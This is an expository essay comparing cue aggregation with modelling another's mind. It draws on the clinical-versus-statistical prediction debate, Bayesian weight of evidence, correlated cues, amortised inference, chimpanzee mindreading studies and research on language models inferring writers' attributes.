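# Whether adding up many weak cues differs in kind from modelling a mind

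## Two ways to judge a stranger from a short text

Readers can learn a good deal about a stranger from a few sentences of writing. They guess at the writer's age, education, home region, mood and next actions, and computer programs now make the same guesses. One common account is that the reader adds up many small statistical hints. The other is that the reader forms a picture of the writer's mind, with its beliefs and wishes, and works out what a person with that mind would write and do. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1930s over whether these accounts describe different things, and language models have reopened the argument.

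Suppose that the manager of a small firm receives this message from a candidate:

"Thank you for the offer, and for answering my questions about the hours so quickly. I thought about it all weekend and I'm going to say no. Everyone I met was lovely. I hope you find somebody soon."

Two colleagues who have never met the candidate read her message. One of them, the scorer, has a list of several hundred features of wording, each with a number. "Lovely" might count a little towards the writer being British. So might "somebody" instead of "someone", "say no" where many applicants write "decline", or the lack of any mention of pay. Each feature slightly shifts the scorer's estimate of something about her. After adding up the shifts, the scorer might conclude that she is probably over thirty, and that one in five candidates who write like this will reconsider.

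The other colleague, the interpreter, asks what she believes about the firm and what she wants. She refused after getting an answer to her question about the hours, so perhaps the answer led her to expect late work and she wants her evenings free. She praises the people, so they are probably not the reason. The interpreter concludes that fixed hours might bring her back, but more money would not.

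The word "lovely" is a cue here, meaning an observable feature, such as a word or a gesture, that is statistically related to something unobserved about a person. It is a weak cue because alone it makes a guess only slightly better than chance. The scorer uses cue aggregation, which means reaching a judgment through a weighted or otherwise learned combination of many cues. The interpreter uses a model of a mind, which is a representation of a person's beliefs, desires and traits, and of how these produce behaviour. The interpreter also has only cues to start from, since nobody can see a belief. Any difference between the two colleagues is in how they get from the words to the guess.

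### Language models as readers of strangers

A text predictor is a system trained to predict the next piece of text, such as a language model before further training. The chat assistants that most people use are text predictors that companies have trained further, for instance to follow instructions. Given the opening of a document, a text predictor assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers so that whatever actually came next gets a higher probability. This training doesn't explicitly target information about writers, but such information can improve prediction because different writers continue differently. After "I thought about it all weekend and", for example, a candidate with a rival offer tends to continue differently from a candidate with small children, so anything in the opening that helps to tell them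 apart also helps the prediction. The system could tell them apart using a great many correlations between words, or using something like the interpreter's picture.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured how much such systems can infer. They took 520 public profiles from the forum site Reddit, containing 5,814 comments, and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then asked nine language models to guess these attributes from the comments. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best of the nine, matched the label with its first guess 85.5 percent of the time and with one of its top three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. The researchers had inferred the labels themselves, using forum names and web searches that the models did not have. The score therefore measures agreement with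 careful human readers, who may have been wrong about some of the people. The models also had whole profiles to work from, which offer much more evidence than a four-sentence message.

In one example from Staab and colleagues, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. A guess like this needs one strong cue and a fact about traffic, not a long sum of cues or a theory of the writer's mind. Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, dates, ages and organisations. Accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to about 55 percent, which is still high for text with no detected place names. Accuracy fell by 41 points on the labels that the annotators had found easiest and by less than 8 points on the hardest, though the hardest group held about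 twenty labels at most. The tool had left regional slang and context in place, and these were enough for many of the guesses.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, found that open models inferred around half of the attributes correctly when the writer had taken no precautions. The texts were different from those in the earlier work, and most of the models were smaller than GPT-4. They argue that hiding sensitive cues has a built-in limit, because a model can still reason its way to the attribute from what remains. Their tool for rewriting texts works rather like the scorer and the interpreter combined. It ranks the words of a text by attention, the weight that a model's last layer puts on each word just before the answer, and keeps the top few. A model also writes out, step by step, how somebody could infer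 the attribute from the text. An editing model then uses both the word list and the reasoning.

Neither attention nor a model's written reasoning records how the model reached its guess. Attention is only a rough guide to which words affected the answer, and a model can write a plausible chain of reasoning for a guess it reached some other way. Accuracy can't show which method a model used either, because adding up cues well enough would produce the same score as modelling the writer well enough. Researchers have begun to look for the difference inside the models.

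### Allport, Sarbin and Meehl

Psychologists had this argument about human judges long before anyone could have it about machines. Young's *Method, Generalization, and Prediction in Social Psychology* (1933) sorted the field's methods into two large classes, the statistical and the case study. Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist of personality, used this division to pose a challenge in his presidential address to the American Psychological Association in September 1939.

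In *The Psychologist's Frame of Reference*, Allport (1940) distinguished actuarial prediction, the kind insurers make from tables, from prediction of the individual. His example was John Brown, a prisoner up for parole. If 72 percent of men with similar histories succeed on parole, Allport thought it an obvious error to conclude, as many people do, that John has a 72 percent chance. The figure describes the group, and "It tells us nothing about John." Someone who knew John well enough could say that he was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, because his attitudes, what his past means to him and his surroundings already contain the beginnings of his future. Allport added that, for a determinist, John's chances are either zero or 100 percent.

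Allport also thought that knowledge of the individual offered more than better forecasts. He wanted a psychology that could predict what will happen to a particular child's IQ "if we change his environment in a certain way". He distinguished prediction from understanding, which he defined as the ability to place details within a pattern of thought. In his view, an observer has to grasp what matters to a person to understand what that person does. Otherwise, the observer will fill in the pattern with their own assumptions. Allport conceded that nobody knew how valid most clinicians' predictions were, and he suggested that psychologists study how statesmen, lawyers and head waiters predict people's behaviour so well.

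The argument from determinism is weaker than it sounds, because a probability reflects what the predictor knows and can be sensible even when the outcome is fixed. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, but a person who has not looked can still reasonably give heads a 50% chance.

Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, challenged the distinction itself. Sarbin (1941), in *Clinical Psychology*, argued that a diagnosis has meaning only when it predicts something, and that every prediction is a statement of probability based on experience. The psychologist may write it as a regression equation, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, or state it as a crude generalisation from clinical work. In a 1944 article on the logic of prediction in psychology, Sarbin argued at length that anyone who predicts what an individual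 will do is already doing statistics. On this view, knowing John's attitudes helps only because men with such attitudes have tended to behave in certain ways. Each new fact about John puts him in a narrower class of men, and the probability of the prediction might rise from 72 percent to 90 and then to 97. Allport's near-certainty would be the limit of this process and could not be reached any other way.

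Sarbin's reply explains well what justifies trusting a forecast, but is less convincing about how people make one. The interpreter may never have met a candidate who asked about hours and then refused, and may simply have imagined being in her place. Sarbin could answer that such imagining deserves trust only so far as it has a good record. That is true, but even an interpreter with a good record may have reached the forecast by imagining rather than by counting past cases.

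In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist and psychotherapist Paul Meehl distinguished gathering data from combining it. A psychologist can gather facts from tests, interviews or general impressions. Someone then has to combine them, either in their head or by a fixed rule, and for Meehl only this step makes a prediction clinical or statistical. An interviewer's hunch can go into a formula once somebody writes it down as a number, so the interpreter's idea that the candidate wants her evenings free could become a line on the scorer's list.

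Studies could answer the question in that form. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of several, including one that bears directly on Allport's example. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons and counted, for each man, how many of 21 background factors were favorable or unfavorable to success. Predictions of success based on the count were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure based on the count were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also been free to set some cases aside as doubtful.

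Sarbin studied 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into a two-variable equation. Counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers plus further tests, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated with actual grades at .35 for men and .69 for women; the clerk's correlated at .45 and .70. Meehl found no significant difference between the methods, although the counsellors had far more information.

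Another study examined clients' progress in social casework. Skilled readers rated a handful of factors in each initial interview, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated with later progress at .52 in a new sample. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another. Evidently they could identify the relevant information in a case but could not combine it into an accurate prediction.

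Meehl counted 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He still thought Sarbin's general conclusion was premature, because nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. But the pattern held up in the 136 studies Meehl cited in a 1996 preface, which Pollock also quotes. No more than 5 percent of them favoured the clinician's informal judgment. William Grove wrote in *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) that nobody had much improved on Meehl's defence of applying group probabilities to individuals.

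Meehl still credited clinicians with some understanding. He allowed that a formula giving a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema is useless once someone learns that he has just broken his leg, though he thought clinicians seldom have a fact that decisive. He also believed that therapists have special powers because they are the same sort of creature as their clients, but he doubted that plain forecasting was the place to show them. His tally therefore did not end the older opposition between the idiographic approach, which studies the unique person, and the nomothetic approach, which searches for general laws. Holt (1962), a former pupil of Allport, was still wrestling with it in *Individuality and generalization in the psychology of personality*.

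### Four meanings of "different in kind"

The quarrel lasted partly because Allport had made several claims at once, and Meehl's studies tested only one of them. The claim that modelling a mind differs in kind from adding up cues can mean at least four things.

A difference in kind can mean that the two methods give different answers. To test this, the scorer and the interpreter read the same hundred refusals and predict which candidates would reconsider, and someone counts each one's correct predictions. Meehl made comparisons like this. At least for people much like those the formula was built on, his results are evidence against the claim that judges who combine the facts in their heads usually forecast better.

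A difference in kind can mean a different internal organisation. A printed multiplication table and a child who has learned to multiply agree on everything up to twelve times twelve, but they work differently. For the message, the difference is whether anything between the words and the guess represents "wants her evenings free". That would be a hidden variable, meaning an unobserved quantity, such as a belief or a trait, that a reader infers from cues and uses to predict other things. A reader with such a variable could use it to explain the question about hours, predict the refusal and guess how she would answer an invitation to a Thursday dinner. A scorer with a separate list of weights for each prediction has no such variable, however accurate the lists are. We cannot tell from a single guess which arrangement produced it.

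The difference may instead lie in the range of questions each method can answer when conditions change. The printed multiplication table, for example, has no entry for thirteen times fourteen. Predicting how Allport's child would behave in a new environment raises the same problem, as does the manager's most practical question, whether the candidate would have accepted if the firm had fixed the hours. Answering a what-if question like the manager's calls for something like a causal model, a representation of what causes what that can be used to work out what would happen if something were changed.

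The scorer's numbers come from past candidates and the offers they got. If candidates start having a chatbot write their refusals, "lovely" may no longer predict what it used to. That would be a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it now meets. The interpreter can be misled by this too, and may already be wrong about the evenings, but can at least give an answer about fixed hours. Sarbin would not have conceded this point to Allport. He held that treatment, too, rests on predictions of how a person will behave under alternative conditions. Whether records of past cases can supply those predictions depends a good deal on whether anyone has tried the alternative on similar people.

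Finally, the claim can be about explanation. "She refused because she expected to lose her evenings" gives the candidate's own reason, whereas "Her wording scored high for refusal" explains only why the scorer expected her to refuse. Allport had this difference in mind when he distinguished understanding from prediction, and no number of correct forecasts could refute him on this point. A critic can still reply that once a reader can say correctly what she would do under every offer the firm might make, there is nothing further to understand about her. Allport would also have wanted to know how the job had looked to her.

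## How a sum of weak cues becomes an inference about a person

Someone who adds up features of wording and someone who pictures the writer's mind can give the same answers about every message. Whether the two agree depends on how the cues relate to one another, a condition that can be stated precisely in probability theory.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people who write to the firm are British, and that "lovely" appears in 30 percent of messages from British writers and 10 percent of messages from everyone else. The manager can then expect 60 British messages containing the word and 80 others. The odds that the writer of such a message is British, meaning the probability that she is divided by the probability that she isn't, are 60 to 80, or 3/4. Before the manager saw the word, the odds were 200 to 800, or 1/4. The word tripled the odds, and three is 30 percent divided by 10 percent. This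 is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue if the claim is true ÷ probability of the cue if the claim is false)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each cue then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. For several cues this works if they are independent given the hidden attribute. Among British writers, those who write "lovely" must be no more and no less likely than the rest to write "somebody", and the same must hold among the other writers. Then:

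log-odds after all the cues = log-odds before + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each weight w is the logarithm of one cue's ratio. Calculating each weight separately is correct only if the cues are independent. If they aren't, the ratio for "somebody" has to be calculated from writers who have already used "lovely".

Turing (2015) used this method to break ciphers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades. The paper illustrates the method by estimating whether a man died of heart failure, given that he died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. In figures Turing called hopelessly inaccurate, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, against a quarter of other men, so this cue multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3. The father's death multiplies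 them by 12/5 and the ground-floor bedroom by 10. Turing added the logarithms of these ratios, measured in decibans, where ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The three cues contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, and the starting odds of 1/4 subtract 6. The total of 12.1 decibans means odds of about 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure. Turing noted that some problems involve thousands of such factors.

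The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, he argued that two conditions nearly determine this measure. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and the final probability should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. Any measure that meets these conditions must rise with the ratio, and taking the logarithm lets successive weights be added. The absence of a cue also counts as evidence. If a die is either fair or loaded to give a six a third of the time, each six is worth 3 decibans in favour of loading and every other throw is worth about 1 deciban against. Good thought that a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling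 Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses decibans to measure how far evidence moves a language model's belief in a hypothesis, whatever the model believed at the start.

Both of the manager's colleagues can therefore be doing the same calculation. The interpreter can imagine the message coming from a British writer, then from somebody else, and compare how likely it would be in each case. The scorer can look up a number for each word and add the numbers up. If they start from the same odds and the scorer's numbers are the logarithms of the interpreter's ratios, they will agree on every possible message.

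Turing's example also shows that the sum doesn't require knowing what causes the cues. A man's bad heart may lead him to sleep downstairs, but it can't have killed his father. Both facts enter the sum the same way, because Bayes' rule uses only how often each fact accompanies heart failure. Either a model of how an attribute produces its cues or a good table of frequencies can supply the right weights.

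### Two ways to find the weights

Statisticians have two standard methods for finding the weights. Naive Bayes counts how often each cue appears among people with the attribute and among people without it, then turns the counts into log ratios and adds them. It is called naive because it assumes that the cues are independent within each group. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until the total best predicts the attribute in past cases, without assuming anything about how either group produces its cues. For yes-or-no cues, both methods end with a list of weights and a starting value, and it is impossible to tell from these numbers alone which method produced them.

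Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared how naive Bayes and logistic regression learn from past cases. Given unlimited cases, logistic regression makes at most as many errors as naive Bayes. If "lovely" and "somebody" nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can share one weight between them. But naive Bayes can get close to its own best performance with far fewer cases. Under conditions that Ng and Jordan specify, the number of cases it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of cues, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of cues. Going from 1,000 cues to a million would then double the cases needed for naive Bayes and multiply those needed for logistic regression by a thousand. Their experiments on 15 data sets broadly followed this pattern, with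 naive Bayes often ahead on small samples and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it on larger ones. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that sample size so reliably determines which method does better.

An account of how people produce cues, even a crude and partly false one, can greatly reduce the data needed to draw an inference about a person. The final answer is a weighted sum of the cues with or without such an account.

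### A thousand weak cues

Sums of this kind can be very accurate. Suppose that half of all writers have the attribute, and that each of 1,000 yes-or-no cues points to the right answer for 52.5 percent of writers. Each cue provides about 0.43 decibans of evidence, less than half of what Good thought a person could notice. Because the cues are equally accurate, they get equal weights, and adding them up is the same as taking a majority vote. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no rule does better when the cues are independent and the starting odds are even. Burgess's parole count added up 21 background factors in this simple way.

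On average, 525 of the 1,000 cues will be right. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.525 × 0.475, or about 15.8. The vote is wrong only when fewer than 500 cues are right. Since 500 is about 1.6 standard deviations below the average, the vote is wrong for around 6 percent of writers and right for about 94 percent.

Now suppose that any two cues have a correlation of 0.01, both among writers who share the attribute and among those who lack it. That is too weak to notice in a single pair of words, but 1,000 cues make almost half a million pairs. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The standard deviation rises to about 52. The average is still 25 cues above the halfway mark, but that is now less than half a standard deviation, so accuracy falls to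 about 68 percent.

Adding more cues hardly improves accuracy, which levels off near 69 percent because the lead of the right answer and the standard deviation grow in the same proportion. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. Here the 1,000 cues are worth about 91 independent cues, and infinitely many would be worth 100.

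These figures assume that one shared influence, with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, moves all the cues. Some such assumption is necessary, because other patterns of dependence with the same correlation of 0.01 would give other figures. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a long literature on the same problem among voters, including Kaniovski's result that the accuracy of each vote and the correlation between pairs don't determine how often the majority is right. The ceiling is also familiar from this literature, which shows that if enough voters follow one opinion leader, the majority's accuracy has an upper limit however many people vote.

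A shared influence does this much damage because it affects each cue more than the attribute does. Suppose the attribute is being British and the influence is the writer's mood. A correlation of 0.01 between cues means that mood typically raises or lowers the chance of each cue pointing to "British" by about five percentage points, while being British moves it only two and a half points from an even chance. A good mood can therefore make an American writer look more British across a thousand cues at once.

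Ignoring the correlation also makes the scorer far too confident. With the original weights, the total would give odds of more than 200 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer for about one writer in six. Dividing every weight by 11 roughly corrects the overconfidence but leaves accuracy at 68 percent, because each writer's total stays on the same side of zero.

The same arithmetic applies to how much information a population of neurons can convey. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded around 330 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. They shuffled the recordings so that each neuron's response came from a different showing of the same stripes, which removed the shared fluctuations. In the shuffled data, information about the direction of movement grew in proportion to the number of neurons.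 In the real data, each extra neuron added less than the one before. The paper also notes that correlation can be harmless or even helpful. It limits the total information when the shared fluctuation looks like a change in what the observer is trying to detect, as mood does in the example.

### Recovering what the shared influence hides

Once the writer's mood is fixed, the cues are independent again, so a reader who knew exactly how far the mood had shifted them could subtract the shift and get back to about 94 percent. The reader can't work out the shift from the 1,000 cues alone, because a cheerful foreigner and a gloomy Briton may produce the same total. That requires other evidence, which mood and nationality affect differently.

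An ordinary weighted sum can use a cue that is uninformative on its own. Suppose that people use more exclamation marks when they are cheerful, and that British and other writers use them equally often, so that exclamation marks alone are useless for guessing nationality. If warm wording has a positive weight in the sum, exclamation marks should have a negative one, because they show how much of the warmth comes from mood. Logistic regression could find that weight without anyone having thought of mood. A reader who estimates the mood explicitly would make the same correction here, and could also use the estimate for other predictions.

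Topic causes this problem in real text. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to identify which of ten native languages a Reddit user spoke from their posts in English. It was right 52.5 percent of the time on forums about Europe, like those in its training data, and 25.7 percent of the time on other forums. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The words most typical of Finnish speakers in the training posts included "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia". Anyone discussing Finland may use several of these words together, whatever their native language. When the researchers masked the 20 words most strongly associated with each language, accuracy on the European forums fell to 32.8 percent.

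Kumar and colleagues' remedy starts by estimating the topic from log-odds scores for individual words. One network then learns to predict the writer's native language, while a second tries to recover the topic from the first network's internal state. Training pushes the first network towards internal states from which the second can't recover the topic. The researchers tested this on English exam essays by speakers of eleven languages. On essay questions absent from the training data, the first network was right 60.4 percent of the time. With topics from a standard topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, the same procedure was right only 50.1 percent of the time, so the better topic estimates added about ten percentage points.

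Topic can be good evidence about a person, so removing it altogether is cruder than allowing for it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers in computational linguistics. The model was given five keywords and asked to name a senior and an early-career researcher who work on the subject, and 12 percent of the time it named one of the paper's authors. It did so 53 percent of the time with the title and abstract, and more often still with the full text. In other settings, topic is a poor guide. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a homeowner who receives an anonymous threat about the state of the yard and suspects the neighbour. The neighbour's other writing probably isn't about yards, so an investigator would do better to compare habits of style.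 But *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which models the styles of 40,000 authors, acknowledges that there is no perfect way to separate style from topic.

### Where addition fails

Some inferences cannot be made with any weighted sum of the original cues. For example, a woman opens the left of two kitchen drawers, one holding tea and the other coffee. This means she wants tea if she believes the tea is in that drawer, but coffee if she believes the tea is in the right one.

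| She believes the tea is in | She opens | She wants |
|---|---|---|
| the left drawer | the left drawer | tea |
| the left drawer | the right drawer | coffee |
| the right drawer | the left drawer | coffee |
| the right drawer | the right drawer | tea |

Suppose all four cases are equally likely. Half of the people who open the left drawer want tea, so the act alone provides zero decibans of evidence. Half of the people who believe the tea is on the left want tea, so the belief alone provides none either. A scorer who weighed each cue separately would discard both, but together they determine whether the person wants tea.

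No other choice of weights would help. A linear rule gives a points for opening the left drawer and b points for believing that the tea is on the left, adds a constant c, and guesses "tea" whenever the total is above zero. The two tea rows require a + b + c and c to be positive, so their sum, a + b + 2c, must be positive. The two coffee rows require b + c and a + c to be negative, so the same sum must also be negative, which is a contradiction. This limit applies to both naive Bayes and logistic regression, and Ng and Jordan note that neither can do well on problems far from what a linear rule can separate.

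The drawer breaks the independence condition differently from mood. Mood moved the cues together to the same extent in both groups, and a sum could allow for that. With the drawer, the relation between the two cues is the evidence of what someone wants, because opening the left drawer always goes with believing that the tea is there among people who want tea, and never does among people who want coffee.

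The scorer can repair the list by adding the cue "opened the drawer where she thinks the tea is", which gives the right answer every time. It is hard to know which entry to add, because 1,000 cues form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An interpreter who assumes that people look for what they want where they think it is knows at once which pair matters. Inverse planning uses the same assumption. It infers goals and beliefs by calculating which ones would have led a roughly rational agent to act as observed. It also allows for uncertainty about the belief. If someone saw her put the tea away on the left, and such sightings correctly indicate belief 80 percent of the time, then her opening the left drawer makes it 80 percent likely that she wants tea.

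A neural network can learn to combine cues in this way. It passes weighted sums through intermediate units that respond nonlinearly, for instance only when the total crosses a threshold. One unit can respond when she opens the left drawer and believes that the tea is there, and another when she opens the right drawer and believes that the tea is there. The network then outputs "tea" if either unit is active. Language models contain many layers of such units, so anyone who says that they only add up correlates cannot mean a plain weighted sum of words. The scorer with the extra entry and the interpreter will give the same answer for everyone who opens a drawer. People can still dispute whether the combinations that a network learns amount to beliefs and desires, and what else the network can do with them.

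### Learning to give the answer directly

An interpreter who considered every possible belief and desire for every new message would need a lot of time. Amortised inference avoids this by doing most of the computation in advance. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a large amount of computation done once, during training, after which each new case needs only a quick pass through a network. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, applied the idea to models of how hidden causes lead to observations. Their algorithms learn to infer likely causes from observations.

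A network can be trained on the kitchen example. A program picks a belief and a desire at random and works out which drawer the woman would open. The network receives the belief and the act and assigns a probability to each desire. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability it gave to the desire the program picked, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the network's probabilities approach the posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. From then on, the network answers in one step. An observer would see cues go in and a probability come out, though the training cases came from a model of how beliefs and desires produce acts.

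People also seem to reuse inferences. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, showed 146 participants a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Participants used what they learned about some officers to judge whether others had defected, and one of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. A person's answer to the easier question helped predict their answer to the harder one only when the easier question came first, and the correlation was modest (.28). In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar question with no reusable step, if they had already seen the easier one.

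The method Gershman and Goodman describe is more flexible than a network trained for one question, because it can reuse stored answers as parts of new ones. But it also makes the manager's colleagues harder to tell apart. An interpreter who has read thousands of refusals may no longer work anything out, and may simply react to the wording, as the scorer does with a list.

Text predictors train on a similar task, but their cases come from real writers with hidden attributes instead of a program written to generate them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the standard proof of what an ideal predictor would output. If a hidden attribute affects what comes next, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss averages the predictions that would be right for each value of the attribute, weighting each by the posterior probability of that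 value given the text so far. The proof holds for any kind of predictor. It shows which outputs are best but does not show whether anything inside the system represents the attribute.

Experiments have tested how close real networks come to this ideal. Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on puzzles for which they could calculate the exact posterior. In one puzzle, each sequence used a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network had to rule out outputs that had already appeared. There are about 2.4 billion billion such pairings and training used 100,000, so memorising them could not help. The network's uncertainty matched the exact answer to within about a thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of similar size, without the transformer's mechanism for looking back at earlier items, did worse by orders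 of magnitude. Evidently, a network that can represent a combination of cues in principle won't necessarily learn it. The researchers limit their claim to what the transformers output, on problems where evidence arrives step by step. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on common statistical models with hidden factors. They produced posteriors of similar quality to those of much slower standard methods.

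Nobody can calculate the true posterior in a full-sized language model, but researchers can check whether evidence adds up as it should. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a certain kind of person would answer questions about themselves, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. They used a formula that adds accumulated evidence to initial log-odds, and its predictions had a correlation of .98 with the results on held-out data. Each further example counted for somewhat less than the one before. A careful scorer would also discount overlapping cues, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted the discount to the model's behaviour rather than deriving it from any overlap.

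Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, describe an "amortization gap" between the estimates a network gives in one step and the better ones that further calculation on the individual case would reach. A change in the facts can widen this gap. If someone swaps the labels on the drawers and everyone now believes the labels, an interpreter can revise the belief and reason as before, while a network trained only on words and acts from the old kitchen has no separate belief to revise. How much worse a network's estimates become depends on its training data. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the transformers of Reuter and colleagues, trained on many different simulated data sets, often stayed close to the full Bayesian answer when the test data differed from the training data.

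## What a shared hidden variable adds to a list of cues

Someone predicting what a person will do can go straight from cues to a prediction, or can first estimate what the person sees, believes or wants and predict from that. Researchers have argued in most detail about how to tell these two methods apart in chimpanzees, which can't report how they reach their guesses. The argument began in 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others.

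Much of the later dispute concerns an experiment in which chimpanzees competed for food. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) put a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. A person hid food on the subordinate's side of one barrier while the subordinate watched. The dominant's door was sometimes open during the hiding and sometimes closed. The experimenters then let both animals in, giving the subordinate a head start. Subordinates held back less, and got the food more often, when the dominant had not watched the hiding. They also did better when the dominant had watched but somebody later moved the food without the dominant seeing, and when a different dominant replaced the one that had watched. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees have some understanding of what others have seen and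 therefore know.

### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, had another explanation for all of this. A subordinate might think that the dominant that watched, Joe, saw the food and knows where it is, while the newcomer, Mary, doesn't. But it might only think that Joe was present and facing the food, so he will probably go for it, while Mary was absent and probably won't. Nobody can observe Joe's seeing, so the subordinate must notice that he was present and facing the food before it can attribute seeing to him. Its past experience may already connect those facts with what dominants do next. An animal that reads minds would therefore already have what it needs to make the same prediction without reading minds. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

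Extra control conditions can't solve it, because an experimenter can change what Joe knows only by changing something observable. *Mindreading Animals*, a 2011 book by the philosopher Robert Lurz, makes the general point that every mindreading hypothesis has a matching behaviour-reading hypothesis that uses the same observable grounds. The same holds for the candidate's message. The scorer could go directly from her question about the hours and her refusal to the prediction that fixed hours would bring her back.

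Such a rule is hard to write down. *The Behaviour Reading Demon*, a set of lecture slides, tries to write one for Joe and Mary. Its rule is roughly that a dominant will probably go for food if it was present and facing the food when somebody placed it, and can get to it, and otherwise probably won't. This fails when somebody moved the food after the dominant stopped watching, because the dominant was present and facing the food when it was first placed. The rule therefore has to mention the food's latest position, and it needs exceptions for food that smells strongly or lies where the dominant has recently found some. A longer rule might still work, but Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that the mere possibility of such an explanation doesn't cancel the evidence for mindreading.

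### Counting the links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten answered the logical problem by considering many cues and many responses together. His *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996) treats a mental state as an intervening variable, a single quantity between a range of observations and a range of actions. Heyes's *Animal mindreading* (2014) explains the idea using thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a saline injection each make an animal press a lever faster for fluid, drink more of it, and tolerate more bitter quinine in it. A psychologist could record nine separate links between these three causes and three effects, or only six by supposing that each cause raises thirst and that thirst produces each effect. On Whiten's account, an animal that reads minds does what the psychologist does, with "knows where the food is" in place of thirst.

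An intervening variable of this sort is a hidden variable, and it saves far more links when there are more cues and questions. Suppose the scorer uses 1,000 cues to answer 50 questions about each candidate, such as whether she will reconsider, take a part-time post, or come to a Thursday dinner. Linking every cue to every question takes 50,000 links. If the answers depend only on how much she wants her evenings free, 1,000 links lead into that variable and 50 lead out, for a total of 1,050.

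The two arrangements can still give identical answers. Let aᵢ be the weight of cue i as evidence about the variable, and bⱼ the effect of the variable on the answer to question j. In the simplest case, where everything adds up:

direct weight from cue i to question j = aᵢ × bⱼ

A scorer whose 50,000 weights happen to equal these products will agree with the interpreter about every candidate. But the products are restricted in a way that the scorer's weights are not. If "lovely" counts twice as much as "somebody" for one question, it must count twice as much for all 50. Adding hidden variables loosens this restriction but requires more links. Ten variables need 10,500 links, and 48 need more than the 50,000 it takes to link the cues directly to the questions.

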